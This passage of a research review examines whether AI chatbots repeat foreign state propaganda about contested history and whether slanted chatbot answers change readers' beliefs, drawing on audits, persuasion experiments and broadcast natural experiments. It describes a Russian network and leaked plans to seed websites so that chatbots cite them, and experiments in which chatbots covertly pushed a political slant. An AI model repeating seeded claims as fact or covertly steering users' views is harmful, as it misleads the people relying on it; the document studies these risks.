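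The timing may have mattered too. NewsGuard's report drew wide coverage, and every article about a false claim adds a source where there were few. When UTS (2025) retried some of NewsGuard's questions that November, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims and linked to fact-checkers, and the test turned up no Pravda pages. The author calls the test anecdotal.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the links better than seeding does. They argue that successful seeding would show up across all kinds of questions. They also argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this one translates everything. Neither argument rules out seeding, because established media would normally outrank the network on well-covered topics however hard its operators tried, and a network that republishes everything will fill some voids without targeting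 them. Seeding and data voids can both be present, since a void lets any poor source through, whatever its publisher's purpose.

NewsGuard's staff have given both explanations. In October 2024, before the Pravda audit, its co-chief executive, Crovitz, blamed data voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Sadeghi, writing in Lawfare in June 2025, said that some failures were an unintended consequence of false stories spreading widely and others were caused by deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. The main disagreement is about how much the network achieves. The link counts support Alyukov and colleagues on this, at least for retrieval, because the network's pages appear only when a user asks a narrow question about a poorly covered topic. Link counts can't show whether models also absorbed the network's articles in pretraining.

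The best evidence of intent is a set of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions for its part in Kremlin disinformation campaigns. Bloomberg reported on them in June 2026. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents describe plans for websites in several languages, some resembling Wikipedia, to influence both search engines and chatbots. At least three of the sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents don't show that any chatbot's answers changed.

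### The audits of 2026

Three audits from the summer and autumn of 2026 used newer systems. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet that poses as a human rights group, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to test them on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics that mainstream media had not covered.

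| Audit | Claims | Systems | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demos | 50, from ten articles by one outlet | Five models | 16.6% of 3,000 answers supported or reinforced the claim |
| NPR | 15 false stories, each with a neutral and a leading question | Six chatbots | About three-quarters of answers debunked the story |
| GDI | Contested or false claims in data voids | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% and 71% of answers repeated the claim |

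GDI's figures are higher than NPR's, but GDI picked the hardest cases and counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it added a warning. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which only Russian state-aligned sites had reported. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation, while Mistral answered yes without any caveat. Among the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or roughly a fifth of all Claude's answers on these topics and a third of Mistral's. Over eight tries at the Volnoye question, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

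In the Demos results, about 52% of answers refuted the claim, while 31% used the outlet's narrative without mentioning where it came from, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Readers of those answers would have no reason to check the source. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources and cites them openly.

NPR also put its questions to ordinary search engines, a comparison the other audits lack. The chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of search results did, and they cited state media at about the same rate. People who switch from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore be no more exposed to state media than before, at least in English. AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories. Google objected that such questions are "rare" in normal use, which is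 a fair point about how often people encounter the problem.

A chatbot's warning may not help readers if it appears late in the answer. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta's chatbot treated it as a report by the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The chatbot did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

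Chatbots do not always link to the pages they open. GDI found that Claude opened more Russian state-aligned pages than Mistral but used fewer of them in its answers. Some of Claude's searches produced no citations, so GDI had to infer the sources from the text. Audits that count only links, including ISD's, can miss these uncited pages.

Removing state sites does not necessarily change the answer either. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which cut the number of cases with those sites in the search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim stayed much the same, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show whether excluding the sites has an effect. If a larger test finds the same result, the likely explanation is that other pages repeat the claims, as the Azerbaijani site did with RT's article.

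### Open and blocked sources in Japan's election

The sources a chatbot can read also depend on which websites allow it access. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, studied this in Japan, in a case with no foreign campaign. In the week before the election of 8 February 2026, they sent 36,300 prompts in Japanese to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search. In each prompt, an invented voter asked which of eleven parties to support, usually after giving a view on one issue.

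When a voter gave a left-leaning view, all five models strongly favoured the Japanese Communist Party. Opposition to amending the constitution, for instance, raised the party's chance of being recommended by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Yet on every issue where the party took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same one. The models rarely recommended the Communist Party to voters who gave no view.

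Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which pages the models could reach. The Japanese Communist Party publishes its newspaper, Akahata, free on an open website, while the country's major newspapers ask AI companies not to crawl theirs. Hall notes in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that the publishers want to protect their income and that two of them, Asahi and Nikkei, have sued the AI search company Perplexity. The party's site was among the models' most cited sources. In a separate test, models recognised newspapers and broadcasters reliably but sometimes classified party pages as news. That mistake is understandable for Akahata, which looks and reads like a newspaper.

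The data in Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* support a weaker claim than the paper's statement that its results "are driven by which sources models can access". The two versions of xAI's Grok drew more on national newspapers than on any other kind of source, and Nikkei was among the sites they cited most, so their access to newspapers was far from completely blocked. Grok still showed some of the largest shifts towards the Communist Party.

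The pattern also largely held without web search. When Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test after the election, a left-leaning view raised GPT-5.4's recommendations of the party by 56 percentage points with search and 60 without. Claude Opus 4.6's results also barely changed without search. Both models must already have associated the party with such views, perhaps because its free articles were also in their training data.

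The effect weakened substantially without search in two of the models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the open pages probably added to the tilt in those two. A foreign ministry's history pages are usually as free to read as Akahata, and they could gain in the same way when a newspaper that disputes them blocks chatbots.

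## Experiments on whether chatbot answers change beliefs

An audit can show that a chatbot's answers favour a government, but not that they change anyone's mind. To test whether they do, researchers randomly assign people to read different answers and then compare what the groups believe. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be a coincidence must come from the answers.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the subject of contested history. In it, 1,912 Americans read about two events in US history. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was the 1968 student protests by the Third World Liberation Front, which wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students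 of colour.

### Two American events in four versions

One group read Wikipedia's accounts of the events, and three groups read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default summaries, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative summaries, they first gave it survey questions with answers from the outlook they wanted it to adopt. All the summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing.

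After each text, participants gave their opinions on related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should promote social justice. Shu and colleagues scored the opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
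| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual opinions vary. This allows comparisons between studies that use different scales. A *d* of 0.14 is small. A randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would have a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts had the same effect. Although nobody had asked for a slant in the default summaries, they still moved readers about half as far as the summaries written to sound liberal.

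The evidence for this default effect is weak. The effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, though this may be because the groups were too small. Each version had about 480 readers, so three equal groups would have about 160 each, enough to reliably detect only an effect about twice as large. But Shu and colleagues also found moderate evidence of no effect in any of the three groups. If that were true, the overall difference would have to come from chance differences in who read which version. By contrast, the liberal summaries shifted all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives.

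The experiment uses Wikipedia as a comparison, not as a neutral standard. In a companion paper, *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) write that they do not believe any source can be "unbiased" and that they chose Wikipedia because people often turn to it for history. GPT-4o left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, which also means that Wikipedia left them slightly more conservative than GPT-4o did. Every group read one text or the other, so the experiment cannot show how far either text moved people from their original opinions.

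The team deliberately chose events that most Americans know little about. People with no settled view of the 1919 Seattle strike may be easier to influence than people in China or Korea who learned about Japanese rule at school. But a Polish user who asks about the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands may know as little about them as the participants knew about the strike. The experiment is a better guide to such users, but it still involved an American model, American readers and a domestic political divide, and no foreign government had a stake in either event.

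Beliefs about what happened matter most for contested history, but Shu and colleagues measured opinions on present-day politics. Someone who reads a sanitised account of a massacre may not change their view of war crimes in general, but may come to believe that far fewer people died than actually did.

### Conversations with uninstructed chatbots

Two other experiments included chatbots without instructions to take a side, with mixed results. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss a policy issue with a language model, which in some conversations had instructions to argue for one side. Across all conversations, voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the position the researchers had measured for that model. The instructed models accounted for the whole effect, shifting opinions by more than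 10 points relative to the uninstructed ones. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would matter.

This result is compatible with the experiment on historical summaries. Many voters already have opinions on policy, while few know anything about the Third World Liberation Front. The two teams also used different baselines. Even so, the result suggests that a slant found by an audit may not change users' views. In the same study, the models expressed strongly partisan positions on many topics when researchers asked them to answer as voters, yet ordinary conversations with them did not measurably change people's views.

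Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied the opinions of 299 American Democrats and Republicans on obscure subjects, including a wildlife law of 1900 and covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Participants could question GPT-3.5 Turbo freely, but hidden instructions gave its answers a liberal slant for some and a conservative slant for others, while a third group used a neutral version. On subjects that liberals usually support, the neutral version unexpectedly moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. A chatbot that its makers consider neutral can therefore shift opinion on an unfamiliar subject.

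The hidden instructions did affect other results. Compared with the neutral version, the conservative version reduced support for the liberal subjects among members of both parties. In a second task, participants divided a city's spare money among four services and then discussed their choices with the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5.

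This study is probably the best guide to what would happen if a government made a developer change a chatbot's standing instructions. Nobody told the participants about the slant. On the obscure subjects, they mostly used the chatbot like a search engine. Four in five began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion, compared with 48% in the budget task. Someone who looks up an unfamiliar border war would probably begin with a factual question too. But the study was small, used a language model that is now very old, and measured opinions immediately afterwards.

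### Chatbots told to persuade

Experiments in which a chatbot tries to change people's minds show roughly how large an answer's effect could be under favourable conditions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, also published in *Science*) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points on a 0–100 scale compared with a control group.

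People who read a single 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o, without a conversation, changed their views by about 7 points. This figure is more relevant to someone who asks one question about a war and reads one answer. On the same scale, the difference between GPT-4o's default history summaries and Wikipedia would be 2.5 points. The comparison is rough because the issues and comparison texts differ, but the default summaries appear to have a much smaller effect than a message written to persuade.

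Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use storytelling or moral appeals, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers suggests that the number of claims matters more to persuasion than whether they are true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The chatbots were more persuasive, and this seems to be largely because they could make about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited a chatbot to the length and speed of human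 messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion, and people could hardly tell which partners had made things up. Official accounts of territorial disputes suit this style of persuasion well because they are full of dates, maps and treaties.

People with settled views are harder to persuade. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe experiments by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. Three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement does. The effects on policy issues were much larger, at over 10 points for a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs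 in Massachusetts.

Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots could sway voters before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, so the effect is not limited to Americans. But these chatbots argued for domestic candidates, and nobody tested whether Poles would accept a foreign government's view of Polish history. The participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. People who ask a chatbot a factual question get no such warning and may be less guarded.

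### Foreign propaganda written by a language model

One experiment used foreign propaganda, though in articles rather than chatbot answers. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write new articles making the same points. In December 2021 they showed the real and generated articles to 8,221 Americans.

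Some of the articles were about contested history. One claimed that the United States had invented reports of a chemical attack by the Syrian government to justify striking a Syrian air base. Another claimed that American attacks in Syria were meant to gain control of an oil-rich region.

Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the article's main claim. Agreement was 47.4% among those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who had read GPT-3's versions. The persuasion rate, the share of unconvinced people whom a message converts, was about 30% for the original articles and 25% for GPT-3's. When a person improved the instructions and picked the best of three generated articles on each subject, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda.

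These effects are large, but the conditions favoured them. The articles were one-sided, the questions restated their main claims, and participants answered soon after reading. Many of the topics were also obscure. Few Americans, for example, would have held a firm belief about whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Goldstein and colleagues told participants afterwards that the articles were propaganda and might be false, and did not test how long the new beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

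The result also does not apply directly to chatbot answers that merely soften an event. Readers can adopt an accusation that an article repeats, but a summary that leaves out a famine makes no claim about it for them to accept. The effect of the omission might show only when someone asks readers what happened.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A single paid conversation differs from normal chatbot use. People may use the same chatbot for months, so small effects could add up, but they may also never mention the subject on which it is slanted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with their own chatbot, which offered web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants.

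The researchers recruited 3,160 voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who had already used the chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

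Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

The hidden version had little effect partly because it rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people assigned to it. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Assuming the hidden version had no effect on them, the average shift among the other 60% was still only about 0.06 standard deviations. Those people averaged about four such conversations each, and the chatbot had instructions to mention basic income only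 in passing.

These results make it less likely that a chatbot could gradually change people's view of a foreign country by inserting remarks into conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. They are weaker evidence about people who ask about history, because someone who asks what happened at Nanjing has raised the subject and gets an answer entirely about it. The effect on that person may be closer to that of reading a persuasive message, while the effect on a population depends on how many people ask.

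Velez and colleagues also ran a side test that resembles this situation more closely. During the first month, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about as much as the default history summaries did. This is one of the few direct comparisons between slanted and balanced answers from the same system. However, the researchers instructed the chatbot to be favourable, so the slant was probably stronger than most accidental ones.

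### How long the changes last

Most of the experiments measure beliefs within minutes of the chatbot's answer. Four tests measured participants' beliefs again later, and part of the effect remained in all four.

| Test | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of social media (Velez and colleagues) | Three weeks | About 60% |
| Political issues, GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | One month | 36% to 42% |
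| Presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues, described by Vargiu and Nai) | One month | About a third |
| Political issues, several models (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Five to ten months | 14% |

In the longest test, the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, because it lasted for months. If a 2.5-point shift from a default answer about history faded at the same rate, it would shrink to less than half a point within a year, which is too small for any of these studies to detect.

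That calculation assumes one exposure. A student who asks the same chatbot about the same war every term might have the slant renewed each time, or might meet other accounts in textbooks and films. None of the follow-ups measured the effect of asking repeatedly about one subject. Beliefs about unfamiliar events may also last longer than political opinions, because people seldom come across anything that contradicts them, but there is no evidence yet either way.

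### What people learn from chatbots

A chatbot can also correct false beliefs. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in Britain research true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude or a Mistral model, and the others used a search engine. Both groups came to believe the true claims more and the false ones less, and the changes were almost identical in size across the two groups. The chatbot users took 6% to 10% less time.

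Both groups also became slightly more progressive in their own political views, again by about the same amount. Without the search-engine group, this shift could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the chatbots. People may change their opinion of a government simply because they learn that a massacre happened, which is one reason an experiment on contested history needs an accurate answer for comparison.

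In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing beliefs. Neither instruction changed the results. The persuasion experiments found large effects, but their tasks were different. In this trial, participants researched factual claims by asking their own questions, and the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so changes in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out.

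Luettgau and colleagues chose issues that British newspapers and official bodies cover thoroughly. Their result is reassuring about well-documented subjects, where chatbots and search engines both have plenty of reliable text to draw on. It may not hold in a data void, or on questions where a developer has trained its model to avoid the facts. The trials included no models with a strong reputation for bias.

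Chatbots may teach history better than some human writers. Karell and colleagues first compared an AI summary of the Seattle strike with an expert blog post, using 193 participants. They then repeated the test with the two events and four versions described above, apparently in the same experiment that measured readers' opinions. Both times, people who read the AI text answered more factual questions correctly (*d* = 0.48). The AI summaries had shorter sentences and were easier to read. Knowing that a machine had written the summaries made no significant difference.

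Readers of the slanted summaries also learned facts better than readers of Wikipedia did. Slant therefore need not leave people knowing fewer facts, and a reader can learn the date of a strike and pick up an attitude to strikes from the same paragraph. But the questions covered only facts that appeared in every version, which made the comparison fair but meant that the test could not detect omissions. Readers of a summary of the Great Leap Forward that left out the famine could still score very well on a quiz about steel targets and communes.

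### Whether people discount a foreign source

People might protect themselves by being sceptical of a rival country's chatbot. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst tested this in April 2026 with 403 American adults (*The persuasive power of large language models*, 2026). Each participant briefly debated a chatbot that argued against their initial view. The researchers told some participants that it was DiscoveryAI, an American product, and others that it was ZhengheAI, a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o with the same instructions.

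Labelling the chatbot as Chinese made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded participants. On average, they moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a scale from 0 to 100. Before the debate, they had rated the supposedly Chinese chatbot as less honest and well-meaning, but just as competent. Evidently they did not need to trust its intentions to accept its arguments. Similarly, only 38.7% of participants in Goldstein and colleagues' study thought the original propaganda articles were trustworthy, yet agreement with the articles' claims nearly doubled.

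The debate topics limit how far this result applies to contested history. They were whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security and whether social media makes people stupid. China has no obvious stake in an American's answer to either. If ZhengheAI had argued that Taiwan has always been Chinese, participants would have had a clear reason to connect the argument with the chatbot's origin. The evidence for no difference was also weaker for surveillance than for social media.

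Warnings can make chatbots less persuasive when they give people a more specific reason for doubt. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. But the chatbot was correcting an error, and the same kind of warning could make people reject an accurate account of their own country's crimes, which would suit a government that accuses foreign chatbots of bias.

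In the study by Fisher and colleagues, participants who recognised that the chatbot was biased were swayed as much as those who did not. Participants who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less, but this knowledge was not randomly assigned, so something else about them may explain the difference.

### The missing cross-border experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people a foreign state's account of history through a chatbot and measures what they then believe about the event or the country. Existing studies each cover part of this. Shu and colleagues used default answers about history, with no foreign state involved. Goldstein and colleagues used foreign propaganda that was not delivered by a chatbot, and Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst used a foreign label without a foreign account.

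Research on other media offers models for the rest. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 8,500 Americans used an imitation of TikTok and some saw pro-China videos. The researchers then asked how favourably participants viewed China and whether they would sign a petition commemorating the Tiananmen killings. To study longer exposure, Kao (2026) rewarded people in Taiwan during the 2020 election campaign for following a newspaper group that he describes as Beijing-backed (*How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*).

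A chatbot version should start from answers that deployed systems have given, such as the one in the audits where Abeja's Japanese model presented China's claim to the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands as fact. The answers should favour several different governments, including one that plays down Washington's part in the 1953 coup in Iran, if auditors find one. They should cover both documented events and open disputes.

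One group would read the slanted answer. A second would read a corrected version of the same length and style, which restored the missing facts or set out the rival claim. A third would read about something unrelated. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the slant, and comparing each with the third would show whether either answer had changed beliefs. Researchers could tell half of each group which country the chatbot's developer was from.

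The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of texts. For the islands, researchers would want participants in Japan and Taiwan, who have probably heard the arguments before, and in countries such as Poland or Indonesia, who mostly have not. Participants should read the answers in the language they would normally use with a chatbot.

The questions afterwards should measure several outcomes separately. For a documented event, participants would say what happened, who was responsible and how sure they were, including about facts the slanted answer left out. For a territorial dispute, they would say whose claim seemed stronger and whether they thought there was a real dispute. They would rate the governments involved only after answering these questions. A slanted answer might well change what people believe about an event without changing their opinion of the country, or the reverse.

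Such an experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the size of the default effect in the American study. If only 40% of that effect remained after a month, the follow-up would need about 5,000 people per group in each country where the researchers wanted a separate result.

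## What foreign broadcasts and search engines did to beliefs

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence on how a foreign state's account changes beliefs comes from older media. Some studies cover years of ordinary listening and viewing, and some measure votes instead of survey answers.

### How terrain can create an experiment

People who tune in to a foreign station often agree with it already, so comparing listeners with non-listeners reveals little about the station's effect. Researchers therefore use natural experiments, in which circumstances outside people's control determine who can hear the message. Hills, forests and distance can block a broadcast signal in one village but not in the next. If the two villages are otherwise alike, a difference in how they vote probably comes from the broadcasts.

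The comparison has to include everyone in both villages, whether or not they listen, because villagers choose what to listen to but not whether the signal reaches them. A separate survey measures how much extra listening the signal produces. The method fails if reception is correlated with something else that affects opinions, such as distance from an old front line, so much of the work is ruling out such correlations.

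### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

The natural experiment closest to contested history took place in a region of eastern Croatia that Serbs occupied during the war of 1991–95. *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) studied how Serbian public radio affected Croats there more than a decade later. During the war, the state broadcaster, Radio-Television of Serbia (RTS), had denied Serbian aggression and covered the victims selectively. Its radio stations still had an official mission to strengthen Serbian national identity, and their coverage of neighbouring countries was mainly about war and war crimes. The broadcasts were intended for listeners in Serbia, but the signal crossed the border, and Croats understood them easily because spoken Serbian and Croatian differ about as much as British and American English.

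In 2009 and 2010 the researchers took a portable receiver to 139 villages, and two people judged in each village centre whether an RTS station was clear enough to listen to. They could hear a station in 16 of the villages. The team also calculated the signal strength in 417 villages from the terrain and the transmitters' positions.

To find out whether Croats listened, the researchers questioned 70 people on the main streets of nine villages. In villages with reception, 26% said they never listened to Serbian radio or didn't know whether they could get it. In villages where the receiver had picked up nothing, 62% said this, though some residents there probably had better radios. Many people seem to have tuned in for the music and heard the news as well. In a 2013 revision of the paper, DellaVigna and colleagues report that listeners were more likely to be fans of Serbian artists, and that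 Croatia had banned some popular Yugoslav-era singers for political reasons.

Croatia's extreme nationalist parties won about 7% of the vote in these villages in the 2007 parliamentary election. Reception of Serbian radio raised their share by 2.3 percentage points, or 2.6 in the revised paper. The moderate nationalist party lost votes, and in some estimates the Social Democrats, the party most neutral towards Serbia, gained votes. Villages with reception were also 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have graffiti such as "Kill a Serb".

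Radio meant to strengthen national feeling among Serbs had therefore made some Croats more hostile to Serbs, a reaction called a backlash. An audit of RTS would have found a clear pro-Serbian slant, but anyone who assumed that listeners adopt the slant they hear would have predicted the wrong result.

The researchers tested several other explanations. Reception measured with a receiver was unrelated to most known characteristics of the villages, including their part in the war. Hungarian radio also crossed the border, but few Croats understand Hungarian, and its reception had no effect on votes. That makes it unlikely that villages with good reception were simply more nationalistic. The effect of Serbian radio was smaller in places with more disabled veterans, possibly because people there already remembered the war vividly.

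The study's weaknesses are that few villages had reception and that the team measured the signal two or three years after the election. The result was similar for the 2011 election, but there was only limited evidence of an effect in 2003, for which the data were poorer. In the revised paper, DellaVigna and colleagues also tried to isolate the part of the signal that depends on terrain, in case the position of the transmitters was related to Croatian nationalism. The effect of calculated signal strength became less precise but remained significant, while the effect of reception as measured by the receiver was no longer significant.

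A laboratory experiment supports the main finding. Eighty Croatian students in Vukovar, a city that Serbs had occupied, listened to 15 minutes of radio. All heard the same two Croatian news items. The third item and two songs came from Croatian radio for one group, from RTS for another, and from B92, a less nationalistic Serbian station, for the rest. Students who heard RTS became the most negative about Serbs, and those who heard B92 became less so. Attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians did not change.

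None of the news items mentioned the war between Serbs and Croats, but one of the RTS songs was about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that song from the effect of the news, but it suggests that a listener can react to a rival nation's view of the past without hearing any claim about what happened.

### The persuasion rate

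A rise of 2.3 points is hard to compare with results from other studies, because it depends on how many people listened and how many would have voted for the nationalists anyway. The persuasion rate corrects for both. It is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it converts:

*f* = [(*y*T − *y*C) / (*e*T − *e*C)] × 1 / (1 − *y*0)

Here *y*T is the share of people who hold the view or take the action in places with the message, and *y*C is the share in places without it. The two *e* terms are the shares exposed to the message in each set of places, and *y*0 is the share who would have held the view or taken the action without any message. Dividing by the difference in exposure attributes the whole change to the extra people who heard the message, and dividing by 1 − *y*0 excludes people who didn't need persuading.

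DellaVigna and colleagues estimate a persuasion rate of 4.3% for Serbian radio. They divide the difference in the extreme nationalists' vote share, 2.26 percentage points, by the difference in listening, 31.3 points, which gives 7.2%. An estimated 5.7% would have voted for the extreme nationalists without Serbian radio, so they divide by the remaining 0.943 to get 7.7%. They then multiply by the turnout of 56.2%, because the vote difference is a share of votes cast, while the listening figure includes people who did not vote. Using calculated signal strength instead of measured reception, they get a persuasion rate of 2.7%.

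Both figures are at the low end of what other researchers have found for media and their intended audiences. They are also less exact than they look, because the estimate of listening depends on the 70 people in nine villages. If the true difference in listening were 20 points instead of 31, the same votes would imply a rate of 6.7%.

The word "persuasion" is also a little misleading here, because RTS did not ask anyone to vote for Croatian nationalists and its managers are unlikely to have wanted the extra votes. The formula measures how many people changed in a direction the researcher chooses, so it works equally well for a backlash.

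The rates of 25% to 30% for Russian and Iranian propaganda articles, described among the persuasion experiments, are several times higher. But participants in that experiment only had to agree with a claim they had just read. Voting for an extreme party is a much bigger step, and Croatian villagers heard other stations and talked to their neighbours before voting.

### Russian television in Ukraine

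In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018), Peisakhin and Rozenas applied the same method to an ongoing dispute. Russian analogue television reached some Ukrainian settlements near the border but not their neighbours. In 2014, after President Yanukovych abandoned office and Russia annexed Crimea, people who received the signal could watch Moscow's version of those events before voting in that year's presidential and parliamentary elections.

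On average, Russian television substantially increased support for pro-Russian parties and candidates. The researchers' survey suggests that it did this by changing people's minds rather than by getting existing supporters to vote.

The average combines opposite reactions. According to Peisakhin and Rozenas's *AJPS Author Summary* (2018), people in places with a record of voting for pro-Russian candidates were more likely to be swayed, while those already unfavourable to Russia either did not change their views or moved further away from it. The overall effect favoured Moscow because the border region had long leaned towards Russia. The same programmes might have reduced the vote for pro-Russian parties in western Ukraine, where few people started out sympathetic.

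Averages can therefore be misleading in chatbot research. If a slanted answer about Crimea moved sympathetic readers one way and hostile readers the other, the average effect could be zero even though many participants had changed their minds. Such polarisation may also suit a government that cares more about dividing a neighbouring country than about being believed there.

The evidence from Serbian radio and Russian television suggests that a foreign broadcaster does best with people who already like its country and may harm its cause among people who fought against that country. Most users who ask a chatbot about another region's history belong to neither group. There is less evidence on them, but Chapman and Gerber (2019) studied how Russian media affected opinion in Kyrgyzstan, where Russian television has a large audience and the war in Ukraine is far away.

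In a study of Kyrgyzstan, frequent viewers of Russian television were more likely than others to blame the West for the conflict in Ukraine, and less likely to view the United States positively. But their opinions about how well Russia protects its residents through social programmes were no different. Many people in Kyrgyzstan have worked in Russia or know someone who has, so they could judge that for themselves. The broadcasts were more effective on topics further from viewers' own experience. People choose how much television to watch, so comparing frequent viewers with others provides weaker evidence than a comparison based on terrain.

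Almost all contested history is remote for almost everyone, in that they cannot check it against personal experience. Nobody in Bishkek, for example, can check an account of Nanjing in 1937 that way.

### West German television in the East

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that West German television increased East Germans' support for the communist regime. Many scholars and policymakers had credited Western broadcasts with helping to end communism in eastern Europe, and they often cited West German television as an example. It was in the viewers' own language, covered East German politics and was more popular than East Germany's own channels.

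West German television signals reached most of East Germany, but terrain and distance from the transmitters largely cut off the Dresden district in the south-east. The researchers used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–89. In the Dresden district, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere.

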